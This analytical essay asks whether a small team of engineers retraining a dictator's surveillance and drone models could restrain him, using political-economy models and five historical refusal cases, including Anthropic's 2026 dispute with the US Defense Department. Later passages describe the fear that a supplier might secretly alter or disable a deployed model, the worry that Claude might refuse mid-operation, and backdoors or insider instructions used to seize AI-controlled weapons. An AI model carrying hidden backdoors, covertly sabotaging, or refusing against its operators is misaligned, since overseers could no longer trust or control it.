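A ruler who tests hard for loyalty may end up with less able people, and some economists think he would choose them anyway. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). One of the two wrote in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) that dictators generally prefer less competent but more loyal subordinates, because competent ones tend to recognise the leader's weaknesses and change sides.

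In an invented example, plotters approach a minister every month, but the ruler is weak enough to fall in only one month out of five. The minister joins them if he thinks they are more likely to win than lose. A poor judge of politics sees a 20% chance of success every month and always stays loyal. A good judge can tell when the ruler is weak and joins only then, when the plot will succeed. The ruler is therefore safer with the poor judge, even though both men like him equally.

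Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, instead modeled a subordinate who chooses in each period how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. The subordinate also has a second task, such as carrying out economic policy. His "outside options" are what he could get if he no longer served this dictator. A capable official who could expect a good job from the next ruler would have less reason to protect the present one than a mediocre official who might lose everything.

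The argument about outside options fits engineers better than the one about plots. A minister who is good at detecting plots is also good at judging when one will succeed, so his skill makes him more dangerous to the ruler. Skill at training a vision model does little to help an engineer predict who will win a coup, but it does make him employable in other countries and in private firms. The engineer who monitors results from the front is a partial exception, because he may learn before most ministers that the drones and the war effort are failing.

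An engineer also can't realistically take the ruler's place in a coup, which is the threat a dictator faces from his right-hand man in a model that Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on. A ruler should therefore be more willing to accept doubtful loyalty in a brilliant engineer than in a brilliant general.

In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to the ruler but raises the stakes for him, so he puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence. He then makes worse decisions, because better-informed subordinates can't stop him, and repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A ruler who had just crushed a protest might therefore replace his best engineers with more loyal ones when his opponents were covering their faces and he most needed skilled engineers.

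These theories are simple. Egorov and Sonin's 2011 paper used what one of them called, in The Moscow Times, a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how something works but is often no use for precise forecasts. A ruler couldn't use it to calculate how much accuracy he would lose by hiring the second-best engineer. Automation probably makes that loss smaller in routine updates, but not when the system fails in an unfamiliar way.

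### What happened to weapons scientists

Nuclear weapons projects show how political control can affect technical work. The political scientist Jacques Hymans compared them in his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). McAllister, Chase and colleagues discuss the book, and Hymans replies, in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013). All seven states that tried to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that Hymans counted from 1970 on, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

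Hymans thinks bad management explains much of the slowdown. In his view, weapons scientists work well when the state gives them ample resources, lets them control how they work and wins their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders in states with weak institutions tend to interfere, and nobody can stop them. In Iraq, political control became suffocating after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear project in 1987. In China, General Nie Rongzhen protected his scientists from interference, and they tested a bomb after about five years, according to a Carnegie Endowment review of the book.

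Two of the reviewers doubted parts of this. Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam's scientists achieved little between 1981 and 1987, even though he mostly left them alone. Kampani blamed the lead scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who insisted on an unproven method of enriching uranium and kept his staff from sharing information. Iraq also lacked skilled people and industry. Kampani also asked why Saddam's missile and chemical weapons programmes succeeded if his style of rule ruined the bomb project.

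Matthew Fuhrmann objected that some personal dictatorships had built the bomb very quickly. The Soviet Union's bomb project was the second most efficient in history, after the American one. Hymans attributes the Soviet success to leaders who respected the project's autonomy. Fuhrmann accepted that this supports the claim about management, but not the claim that the type of state determines how a project is managed. Hymans answered that "institutions are not destiny", and that an exceptional manager can overcome a bad system.

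Both sides' evidence suggests that a dictatorship can get good technical work if it doesn't interfere in how the work is done. Hymans blames political control over methods rather than strict selection of staff. A ruler could vet his engineers' politics thoroughly and still let them choose their own training data and tests. Forbidding them to talk to one another, a natural precaution against leaks, would do more harm than the vetting. According to Kampani, that kind of secrecy was part of what went wrong in Iraq. In a retraining team, it could prevent the engineer who trains a model from learning why it failed at the front.

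Retraining should also survive bad management better than Iraq's bomb project did. Iraq's scientists could work for years without producing a result that Saddam could judge. A retraining team produces a new model every few weeks, and drone crews soon find out whether it recognises trucks. Kampani's broader point, that political leaders lack the expertise to judge what their specialists tell them, still applies to both. In Juan Perón's Argentina, he notes, this led to one of the greatest scientific frauds in modern history.

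### What a regime without courts could add

An American commander has to give reasons for removing someone and can't punish the person's relatives. A ruler with no independent courts could threaten the engineers' families, hire his own relatives, or forbid the engineers to leave the country.

Threatening families works best against acts that the ruler can trace. An engineer who refuses to work or flees abroad can expect his family to be punished, but one who quietly makes a model worse may expect to go undetected. The threat also affects engineers who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, 16 of the 17 failures were accidents, and an engineer who thought his parents might suffer for an accident would have good reason to hide bad test results or avoid changing the model. The drones would then miss trucks, and nobody would tell the ruler why, even though his engineers were obedient.

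Relatives are easier to trust, but few are likely to have the skills. If one adult in 2,000 could do the work, a ruler with 300 adult relatives would probably not have a single qualified one. A clan or home region of 100,000 adults would contain about 50, enough to fill 11 posts but not to be very selective. Relatives without the skills can hold signing keys or supervise, but a supervisor who doesn't understand the work may do what Hymans says Kamel did in Iraq. Relatives can also be disloyal, as Kamel was when he defected to Jordan in 1995.

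If talented engineers are less loyal because they could find good jobs abroad, a travel ban removes that option, and the ruler no longer has to choose mediocre engineers to get dependent ones. The engineers can still read published research and download open-weight models, so isolation may hurt their work less than it would have hurt a nuclear physicist's in the 1970s.

Requiring team members to give up their passports can drive away people the ruler hasn't hired yet. A student who knows about the rule can study something else or leave the country before anyone asks him to join. Yugoslavia lost many of its nuclear scientists to Western Europe. Kampani writes in the discussion by McAllister and colleagues that when Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 nuclear test, the country didn't have the people to build it. He adds that it is hard to tell whether the scientists had left for money or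 for better science.

Such losses would hurt a ruler less if he started with more candidates. If four in ten left, 500 candidates would become 300, and two of the screenings described above would still leave about 133 for the 11 posts. If he started with 30, the same losses would leave 18 before screening and only eight after it. He would then have to relax the vetting or run the system with fewer engineers than his security rules required.

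## What happened when technical staff refused, quit or sabotaged?

A ruler vets his engineers because he fears that some will refuse, quit or sabotage the work. Technical staff and their companies have done all three on surveillance and military projects, and five cases show how their clients coped. The clients include Vichy France, the city of Moscow and the armed forces of two elected governments. None of the cases involves a team that only retrains models, but in each one the client lost, or risked losing, technical work it relied on.

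### René Carmille's punch cards

In 1940 René Carmille was comptroller general of the French Army and an enthusiast for punch cards, which store information as holes that a machine can sort and count. During the German invasion he took control of as many punch-card machines of every make as he could, according to the statistics magazine Significance. The next year he founded a National Statistics Service for the Vichy government, which collaborated with the German occupiers.

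The service received about 110,000 forms from Vichy's office for Jewish affairs, which wanted statistics compiled from them. Carmille told his staff orally to delay the work as long as possible, according to La Jaune et la Rouge (2020), a magazine for graduates of the École polytechnique, where he had studied. After three years, when the Germans arrested him in February 1944, the staff had produced only a harmless, unfinished table without names. The forms were in two regional offices, at Clermont-Ferrand and Limoges, so at least a few other people must have gone along with the delay, but it is unclear how many knew the reason for it.

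Edwin Black made the story famous in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), and some Americans now call Carmille the first hacker. In a popular version, he supposedly also had the machines altered so that they never punched column 11 of each card, which was meant to hold people's answers when a 1941 questionnaire asked whether they were Jewish. Even his admirers at La Jaune et la Rouge play this down, writing that question 11 was used only to excuse from Vichy's compulsory youth camps some young men who had declared themselves Jewish.

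Historians have other reasons for caution. Carmille himself proposed a national census that would identify Jews, so he helped create the danger that his admirers credit him with averting. His service also worked closely with the Interior Ministry, which kept its own files on people. Spoken orders leave no documents, so the evidence for deliberate delay is mostly later testimony and the service's low output.

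If a clerk could code and punch 20 forms an hour, which is only a guess, ten clerks working 40 hours a week would have finished 110,000 forms in under 14 weeks. Ordinary inefficiency could have stretched this to a year, but three years suggests that somebody either wanted the work to be late or didn't care whether it was ever done. A new office that was also trying to give every person in France an identity number might have put the forms last without intending sabotage.

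The Germans sent Carmille to Dachau, where he died in January 1945. He had also been working for the Resistance, and one of his colleagues had taken a sample of Vichy's new identity card to London, so his arrest doesn't prove that the Germans had found out about the delay.

The persecution did not depend on his machines. In Paris, the police official André Tulard had built a card index of Jews from a census the Germans ordered in autumn 1940. Clerks could search it by hand, and the police used it to arrest about 13,000 people in July 1942. By the end of the occupation, the Germans and their French helpers had deported more than 75,000 Jews from France.

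Black contrasts France, where about one Jew in five died, with the Netherlands, where about three in four died and the Germans had an excellent population register. But the Germans didn't occupy southern France until November 1942, and it was much easier to hide in than the Netherlands, so we can't infer from the contrast how many people Carmille saved. At most, he kept one set of forms useless for three years.

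### Google's staff and Project Maven

Google joined the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2017 to help software recognise objects in drone footage. In April 2018 The New York Times published a letter in which employees asked the company to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". More than 3,000 people had signed it by then. By May about 4,000 had signed, and Gizmodo reported that around a dozen employees had resigned in protest.

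Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees, so the signatories were less than 5% of the workforce, and most of them didn't work on Maven. They couldn't stop the software from working, but they could put pressure on Google, which needed to keep and recruit engineers who could easily find jobs elsewhere. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

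The Pentagon therefore had nine months to find a replacement. Google couldn't take back what it had already contributed, and its machine-learning library, TensorFlow, was free for anyone to use. Palantir and other contractors took over the work, and no public account describes Maven stopping because Google had left.

The protest changed what Google did for several years and probably made the Pentagon more careful to have several suppliers for the same task. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

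A smaller group at Google, closer in size to a retraining team, also refused work in the same year. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive government work. The nine were respected in the company, other employees supported them, and managers postponed the feature.

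Nine people did delay the feature, but they had two advantages that a ruler's engineers may lack. Google had no earlier version to fall back on, and it wanted to keep them as employees. Google has since sold air-gapped cloud systems to governments, so it evidently found people to build one.

### NtechLab's founders

Artem Kukharenko and Alexander Kabakov founded NtechLab, one of Moscow's suppliers of face-recognition software. One left Russia in December 2021 and the other in March 2022, just after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They said they had resigned over the company's projects in Russia.

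After the two founders left, NtechLab still owned the code, and the engineers who stayed could go on changing it. Moscow also had algorithms from three other suppliers under contract. NtechLab said its customer ran the software independently. The company had a reason to play down its part in arrests, but if its claim was true, the founders couldn't have switched off the cameras even while they were in charge.

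The authorities do not seem to have needed any special response. Police went on using face-recognition cameras to detain people preventively in 2022, and NtechLab continued to order data labelling from gig workers into 2023. Losing its founders didn't stop the company from growing. By its own count, it expanded from five Russian regions in 2021 to 60 by October 2023.

The founders gave up their positions in the company and their lives in Russia, and the police could carry on as before. Their departure may still have made NtechLab's later models worse than they would otherwise have been. There are no public before-and-after figures for Moscow's cameras, and face recognition loses accuracy so slowly that even a complete stop in retraining would have taken years to show.

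### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the branch of Israeli military intelligence that intercepts communications. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, partly in a data centre in the Netherlands. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them.

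On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft had reviewed its own business records and found support for parts of the Guardian's report. A few executives made the final decision, though it followed pressure from journalists and staff. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel, including those for cybersecurity.

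Because the data and the AI services were on Microsoft's own computers, it could cut off the unit's access in an afternoon, which Google and NtechLab's founders could not do. But by the time it did, seven weeks had passed since the newspapers published their findings. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

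If so, Unit 8200 had already saved the recordings when Microsoft acted. It would still have had to adapt its programs to another company's services, and it may have lost some searches or transcriptions in the meantime. No public evidence shows that the surveillance stopped. If Microsoft had disabled the storage without warning in July, before the newspapers published anything, the unit might have lost access to the recordings, at least until lawyers or diplomats intervened.

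### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened when the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to remove those limits.

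In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to fight without human control, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

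Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but allowed up to six months for agencies that needed time to replace them, such as the Defense Department. Hegseth also banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

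Anthropic, a company with thousands of employees, had refused, and people at the Pentagon were using its model every day. Yet it had no means of enforcing its limits. According to the court, they were purely contractual, and the company could not see how the department used Claude. Once a Claude model was on the department's systems, Anthropic couldn't alter it or shut it down. It could only supply a completely new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving it.

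The department had claimed otherwise. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation or change how it behaved. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to the deployed model, and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a model before delivering it. A ruler would have the same worry about an engineer who trains his models.

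In March the court suspended the measures against Anthropic, and on 27 August it ruled most of them unlawful, mainly because the government had punished the company for its public criticism. But it never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Hegseth had also banned Anthropic under a second law, and challenges to that ban go to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court refused to suspend the ban in April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports, and upheld it on 25 September.

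Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that under the second law a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. The appeals judges thought it reasonable to worry that Claude itself might refuse to cooperate during an operation, since it had once refused to answer researchers' questions at another agency. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings before.

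Meanwhile the Pentagon had to replace Claude. According to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, Palantir had built many of the prompts and workflows in its Maven Smart System on Claude and would have to rebuild parts of the software. Claude is mainly a language model, and in Maven it helped people sort through intelligence. The vision models that pick out vehicles in images came from elsewhere, so Maven could still have done that without Claude.

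Accounts conflict on how quickly the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models. In September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. But several people familiar with the matter said it had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). They also said that Claude had been part of Maven.

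Michael had reason to make the change sound easy, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous. One named source, Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play". By the department's own account, removing Claude completely took 220 days from the President's order, over five weeks longer than the six months allowed.

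The Pentagon kept using the installed models while it prepared the new ones, so Anthropic's refusal did not necessarily delay any military work by 220 days. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir was the contractor responsible for the switch and would probably have said this in any case, but no one seems to have reported an interruption.

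The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, xAI and Google. Google's staff had protested against Maven eight years earlier. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, but their employers still supplied the Pentagon. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. He wanted to use several from then on, so the next company to refuse will probably have less influence than Anthropic did.

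### How much delay did they cause?

The table compares the five cases. "None known" means that no public account describes a stoppage, though one may have happened.

| Case | Who refused | Form of refusal | Delay to the client's work | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmille, 1941–44 | One official and an unknown number of staff | Secret delay, if the heroic account is right | Up to three years for one set of forms | Police card indexes, already in use |
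| Google, 2018 | About 4,000 signatories, of 85,000 employees; about a dozen resignations | Open protest, after which Google let the contract lapse | None known | Palantir and other contractors |
| NtechLab, 2021–22 | Two founders | Resignation and emigration | None known | The remaining staff and three other suppliers |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A few executives, after protests by staff | Disabled some services | None known | Reportedly Amazon |
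| Anthropic, 2026 | The leaders of a company with thousands of employees | Rejected new contract terms | None known, though removing Claude took 220 days | OpenAI, xAI and Google |

The size of the group made little difference. A protest by four thousand people at Google caused no known interruption to Maven, while Carmille may have delayed his forms for three years with a few subordinates' help. How much warning the client had and whether it could get the same work done elsewhere mattered more.

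A client that hears of a refusal can start looking for a replacement while it goes on using what it already has. Let R be the replacement time and K the time for which the old arrangement remains good enough. The client then goes without for

G = max(0, R − K)

Google kept helping the Pentagon for another nine months, and Anthropic's installed models stayed available for longer than it took to replace them, so the Pentagon apparently had no gap in service in either case. Microsoft could have left Unit 8200 no time to move its data by disabling the storage without warning. Instead, newspaper reports gave the unit seven weeks' warning, and moving the data seems to have taken much less than that.

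Secret obstruction can cause a longer delay than an open departure, because the ruler doesn't know he needs a replacement. If a saboteur blocks all useful work for a time S before anyone realises, and replacing him takes a time R, the delay is S + R. With a replacement time of 12 weeks, an engineer who gives three months' notice causes no delay, while one who secretly blocks all the work for a year causes a delay of 64 weeks. Few saboteurs could block everything without attracting attention, so the actual delay would usually be shorter.

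Secrecy was easier for Carmille because he had gathered the machines under his own control, and the officials waiting for the figures couldn't easily tell how long the work should take. The engineer who investigates unfamiliar failures in a retraining team is in a similar position. But he would have to keep deceiving people through his reports for much longer than it takes to refuse, and drone crews would notice trucks the system had missed sooner than Vichy's officials noticed a missing table.

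Sole control also helped the nine Google engineers, because the company had nobody else of their standing who was willing to build the air gap at once. NtechLab's founders didn't have sole control. Anthropic didn't either, because the Pentagon had copies of the models and the final say over installing new ones. A ruler who keeps the signing keys and the current parameters himself has the same protection as the Pentagon, because his engineers can withhold only the next version.

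In all five cases, the client already had a substitute or soon found one. Moscow already had other suppliers when the founders resigned. The Pentagon had to find new ones in both of its disputes, but large American companies were competing for the work. Vichy's substitute was older and cruder than the machines, but it was good enough for mass arrests. Drone crews who look for trucks by eye would be a similar substitute for failing recognition software.

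Security clearance can delay the replacement of a supplier. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before it received a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If a client's only cleared supplier refused to work and no other had started vetting, the new company might wait longer for access to the data than it would take to learn to use it. A ruler could waive the vetting in an emergency, but he would then be trusting people he hadn't checked.

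Unlike the clients in these cases, a ruler at war may be using models that quickly go out of date. Suppose, as in the harshest of the earlier examples, that the enemy changes the appearance of its vehicles every four weeks, and that each change immediately hides 30% of the targets the drones could still detect. The drones would keep 70% of their original detections after the change in week four and 49% after the one in week eight. If commanders need at least 60%, K is eight weeks, and a replacement time of 12 weeks leaves the army below that level for the last four. An open refusal could therefore hurt a ruler at war, even though similar refusals did little to the Pentagon or Moscow.

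### The cases that never became known

Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and they were not a random sample. Newspapers report a protest with 4,000 signatures, but an engineer who quietly ruins a model has good reason to keep it secret, and so does a ruler who catches him. If 15 of 20 engineers succeeded in sabotaging surveillance systems and only the five who failed were exposed, anyone studying the public record would conclude that sabotage always fails.

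Survivors may also exaggerate. After a dictatorship or occupation ends, officials who worked for it have a strong reason to describe slow or careless work as resistance. Carmille died before he could give his own account, but even with access to the archives, historians decades later find it hard to tell whether his delays were sabotage.

Technical staff who simply did their jobs are also missing from the record, because there was no refusal to record. French railway workers are an exception, since historians have asked why they never sabotaged the trains that deported Jews. The article *Le professionnalisme dans la solution finale* attributes this to professional identities and values that had formed long before the war and were hard to change. Railwaymen were skilled, numerous and hard to replace quickly, so they probably had more power to cause delay than Carmille did.

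Most of the evidence also comes from organisations much larger than a retraining team. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic could refuse a government because they had other customers, lawyers and access to the press. Their employees risked their jobs, and Anthropic said it might lose billions of dollars in revenue, but nobody faced a camp like Dachau. A team of 11 in a dictatorship would have less protection. It might also have more direct control over the models than the 4,000 people who signed Google's letter. No well-documented case shows what such a team could do with that control.

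## Would so small a team restrain a ruler or be captured?

No such case is on record, so the best guide to how 11 engineers would behave is research by political scientists and economists on rulers and the subordinates they depend on. Some of that research suggests that the ruler would buy the engineers' loyalty. But a few people with rare skills may also find it easier than a crowd does to refuse together, and they might use their access to help someone else take power.

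### What it costs to buy eleven people

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) explains rulers' behavior by the size of two groups. The "selectorate" is everyone who has a chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in office. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, so the selectorate was large, but Saddam depended only on the Republican Guard and his clan.

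A ruler can spend money on things that benefit everyone, such as public health and the rule of law, or on private rewards for his coalition. Private rewards work best when the coalition is small, because each member gets a larger share. Suppose losing the retraining team would cost a ruler $100 million. He would then pay up to that amount to keep the engineers. Divided equally, that is at most about $9 million each for a team of 11, or about $90,000 each if the work took 1,100 people.

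Nine units is the most the ruler could pay each of the 11 engineers, and he would pay less if they had no better offer. He may not need to buy the loyalty of all 11. On the earlier estimate, four engineers could retrain an army's 12 models if each cycle took 20 hours, and the other seven provided night cover and second signatures. The ruler could dismiss those seven and pay the remaining four up to 25 units each. If only two of the 11 really understood the system, he would have to keep those two and could offer them 50 units each.

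Engineers may not belong to a winning coalition at all. By definition, a ruler falls if members of his coalition defect to a rival and he can't quickly replace them. If all of a city's face-recognition engineers left, he would stay in office and his model would become slightly outdated. An army's engineers come closer to belonging if losing the drones would lose the war. But the argument about private rewards applies to both groups, because it requires only that their departure would hurt him in some way.

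The theory also explains why people who could bring a ruler down often don't. A coalition member who helps a rival to power may lose his place, because the rival will choose his own supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that this risk grows as the selectorate gets larger or the coalition gets smaller. In the earlier screening example, two screenings cut 500 candidates to about 222. If a rival picked his 11 engineers from them at random, each current engineer would have a 5% chance of keeping his post. In the country with only 30 candidates, two screenings left 13, and the chance would be 85%.

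Scarce skills therefore make the engineers harder to capture. An engineer who receives nine units and changes sides could expect 0.45 units from the rival in the first country (5% of nine) and 7.6 in the second. So rulers prefer a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, while coalition members want the selectorate to be small too. A ruler who pays for thousands of students to learn machine learning gets better engineers and also makes his current ones easier to replace.

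A rival would want people who already knew the system, so he wouldn't choose at random. That probably makes the threat of exclusion less worrying to an engineer than to a minister or a party official.

### Fear of the next government

Rulers also appoint people who do well under the existing order and would lose if it changed. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) points out that Saddam recruited heavily from Iraq's Sunni Arab minority for his security services. An engineer from a favoured minority might stay loyal for much less than nine units if he expected the next government to treat his family badly.

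Guilt can have the same effect. An engineer whose model led police to demonstrators, some of whom died in custody, may fear the next government's courts as much as the arresting officers do. The ruler can increase that fear by requiring every member of the team to sign the approval for each new version, so that all their names are on record.

The ruler may also fear the courts. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), the political scientist José Kaire expected leaders who risked international prosecution to go to greater lengths to stay in power, which often means keeping their elites satisfied "at all costs". Engineers working for such a leader could ask for more money, but they would also have more to fear from his fall.

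However, as Zakharov's model suggests, capable people may have less to fear from a new government. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators distrust competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. The same may be true of engineers. After the Second World War, the US Army hired Wernher von Braun and many of the engineers who had developed the V-2 rocket for Nazi Germany, even though the Nazis had forced concentration-camp prisoners to build it.

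In Paine's theory, a competent army stays loyal only when the challengers are so radical that they threaten the whole elite. By the same reasoning, complicity would be a strong reason for an engineer to stay loyal if the opposition planned to dismantle the cameras and put everyone who had worked on them on trial, but a weak one if the likely successor was another general who wanted to keep the cameras running.

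A captured team might make the ruler less dependent on other people. Kaire sees signs of this in China, where a close ally of Xi Jinping heads a new commission that oversees science and technology. The state promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. If the industry produces a new elite whose success depends on the leader, he could use its support to resist the established elites. Kaire says nobody knows yet how far this will go, and he is describing an industry rather than a team of 11 engineers. But a ruler who had bought his engineers' loyalty could also use automated surveillance to monitor his generals.

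### When would a refusal work?

Small numbers help the engineers as well. According to the economic theory of collective action, members of a large group often fail to pursue a common interest because each gains little from his own effort and benefits from everyone else's whether he helps or not. In a small group, one person's share of the benefit may be large enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the others will notice if he doesn't help.

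Suppose getting an order withdrawn would be worth 100 units in total to a team of engineers, and each engineer who joins a refusal takes on a risk equivalent to losing five units. In a team of 11, each would gain about nine units if the refusal succeeded, so joining makes sense for anyone who thinks his own participation will decide the outcome. In a team of 1,100, each would gain only 0.09 units and would stay out. This assumes the engineers have to divide the benefit, such as better pay. If they refuse because they don't want to help kill people, each gets the whole benefit of a clear conscience, and the size of the team matters less.

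A team of 11 is small enough to meet in one room and plan a refusal, but one informer could expose the plan. If each of the organiser's ten colleagues has a 5% chance of reporting the conversation, the chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Since four engineers could keep up with the work, at least eight of the 11 would have to refuse before the retraining fell behind. If the work depends on only two people, they need only talk to each other, and the risk of betrayal is 5%.

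Now suppose the team does refuse an order. The ruler can drop the order, pay or threaten enough engineers to carry on, or replace the team and put up with the damage. Let V be what the order is worth to him and D the damage he would suffer while replacing the team. Let m be the smallest number of engineers who can keep the system running, and q the price at which each of them would obey. The refusal restrains him only if

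V < D and V < m × q

If D is 100, m is four and q is ten, the ruler can buy the four engineers he needs for 40. He would pay that for an order worth 60 to him, but not for one worth 30. Threats lower the price. If each engineer would give eight units to stay out of prison, q falls from ten to two, so the ruler pays only eight units in total and the order worth 30 goes ahead. Where the ruler can imprison anyone he likes, the engineers are therefore more likely to fail the second condition than the first.

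D is close to zero whenever the ruler can restore the work before the model becomes too inaccurate to use. The table applies this to several kinds of system, using the earlier assumptions about how fast models lose accuracy and counting a model as unusable once its detections fall below 60% of their original level.

| System | When would a walkout hurt the ruler? | Could it restrain him? |
|---|---|---|
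| A city's face recognition | After many years, unless many people suddenly cover their faces | Almost never |
| An imported surveillance package | When the supplier's help runs out | Only if the supplier refuses too |
| Army drones, with 10% of detections lost every four weeks | If he needs more than 20 weeks to replace the team | Sometimes, where engineers are scarce |
| Army drones, with 30% lost every four weeks | If he needs more than eight weeks | Yes, if enough engineers hold out |
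| Software that predicts protests | In a crisis | Only if retraining would have improved it |
| Any system that AI agents retrain without people | Never | No |

Ready-made systems shorten the time needed to replace a technical team. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) write in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that China took decades to build its surveillance apparatus, but a government that could never have built one can now buy key parts as a package. That government's own engineers would have little bargaining power, because another vendor could offer to take over the contract.

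Even the drone engineers in the table could probably stop only some orders. A ruler who thinks he will lose power or his life without a particular attack will value that attack at far more than 100 units and accept the damage to his drones. The engineers might get him to drop something he wants less, such as training the drones to recognise ambulances as targets.

### Could the engineers overthrow him?

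An army strong enough to defeat a ruler's enemies is also strong enough to remove him, but weakening it to prevent that may leave him unprotected. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. According to research that McMahon and Slantchev cite, coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that a general who seizes power from a ruler facing a serious enemy must then face that enemy himself. They therefore reject the usual conclusion that a ruler is in most danger from his own army when such an enemy forces him to strengthen it. In their model, a coup by a general with ability θ and forces m succeeds with probability θm ÷ (θm + 1), where the 1 represents the ruler's own defences.

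For example, let θm be 4, so that a coup has an 80% chance of success. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving the present ruler is worth 0.4, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 0.1. He gets nothing if the enemy wins. If the enemy is weak and he has an 80% chance of beating it, loyalty is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.54, so he rebels. If the enemy is strong and he has a 20% chance, loyalty is worth 0.08 and a coup 0.06, so he stays loyal. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that support this by finding that coups were less likely during wars and crises.

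In the model, the dilemma returns when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who thinks the enemy is weak gives the general few forces and is unprepared if the enemy turns out to be strong. If he thinks the enemy is strong, he gives the general more forces, which the general may use against him after learning that the enemy is weak.

Engineers know things that the ruler doesn't, but they command no troops, so m is zero and so is the chance of a successful coup, however able the engineer is. The ruler can therefore hire brilliant engineers as long as he limits what they control. McMahon and Slantchev give similar advice about generals. They dispute the theory, set out earlier, that dictators do better with less competent subordinates, arguing that a ruler can hire an able general, give him fewer forces and save money. For the retraining team, this would mean hiring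 the best people available and keeping the signing keys away from them.

This would change if software commanded the weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that somebody could take over the AI systems controlling a dictator's drones and robots, for instance through a backdoor or instructions that an insider had added. An engineer who could do that would have forces of his own, so m would no longer be zero. Software that only identifies a truck for a human operator doesn't give him that power.

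An engineer could still be a valuable accomplice to someone with troops. He could train the drones' model to overlook the rebels' vehicles, or make the city's cameras miss the plotters on their way to the palace. Suppose a coup's chance of success equals the attackers' share of the two sides' combined strength. If a general's forces equal the ruler's defences, the chance is 50%. If sabotage halves the defences, the chance rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 67%, and the general might pay well for that improvement.

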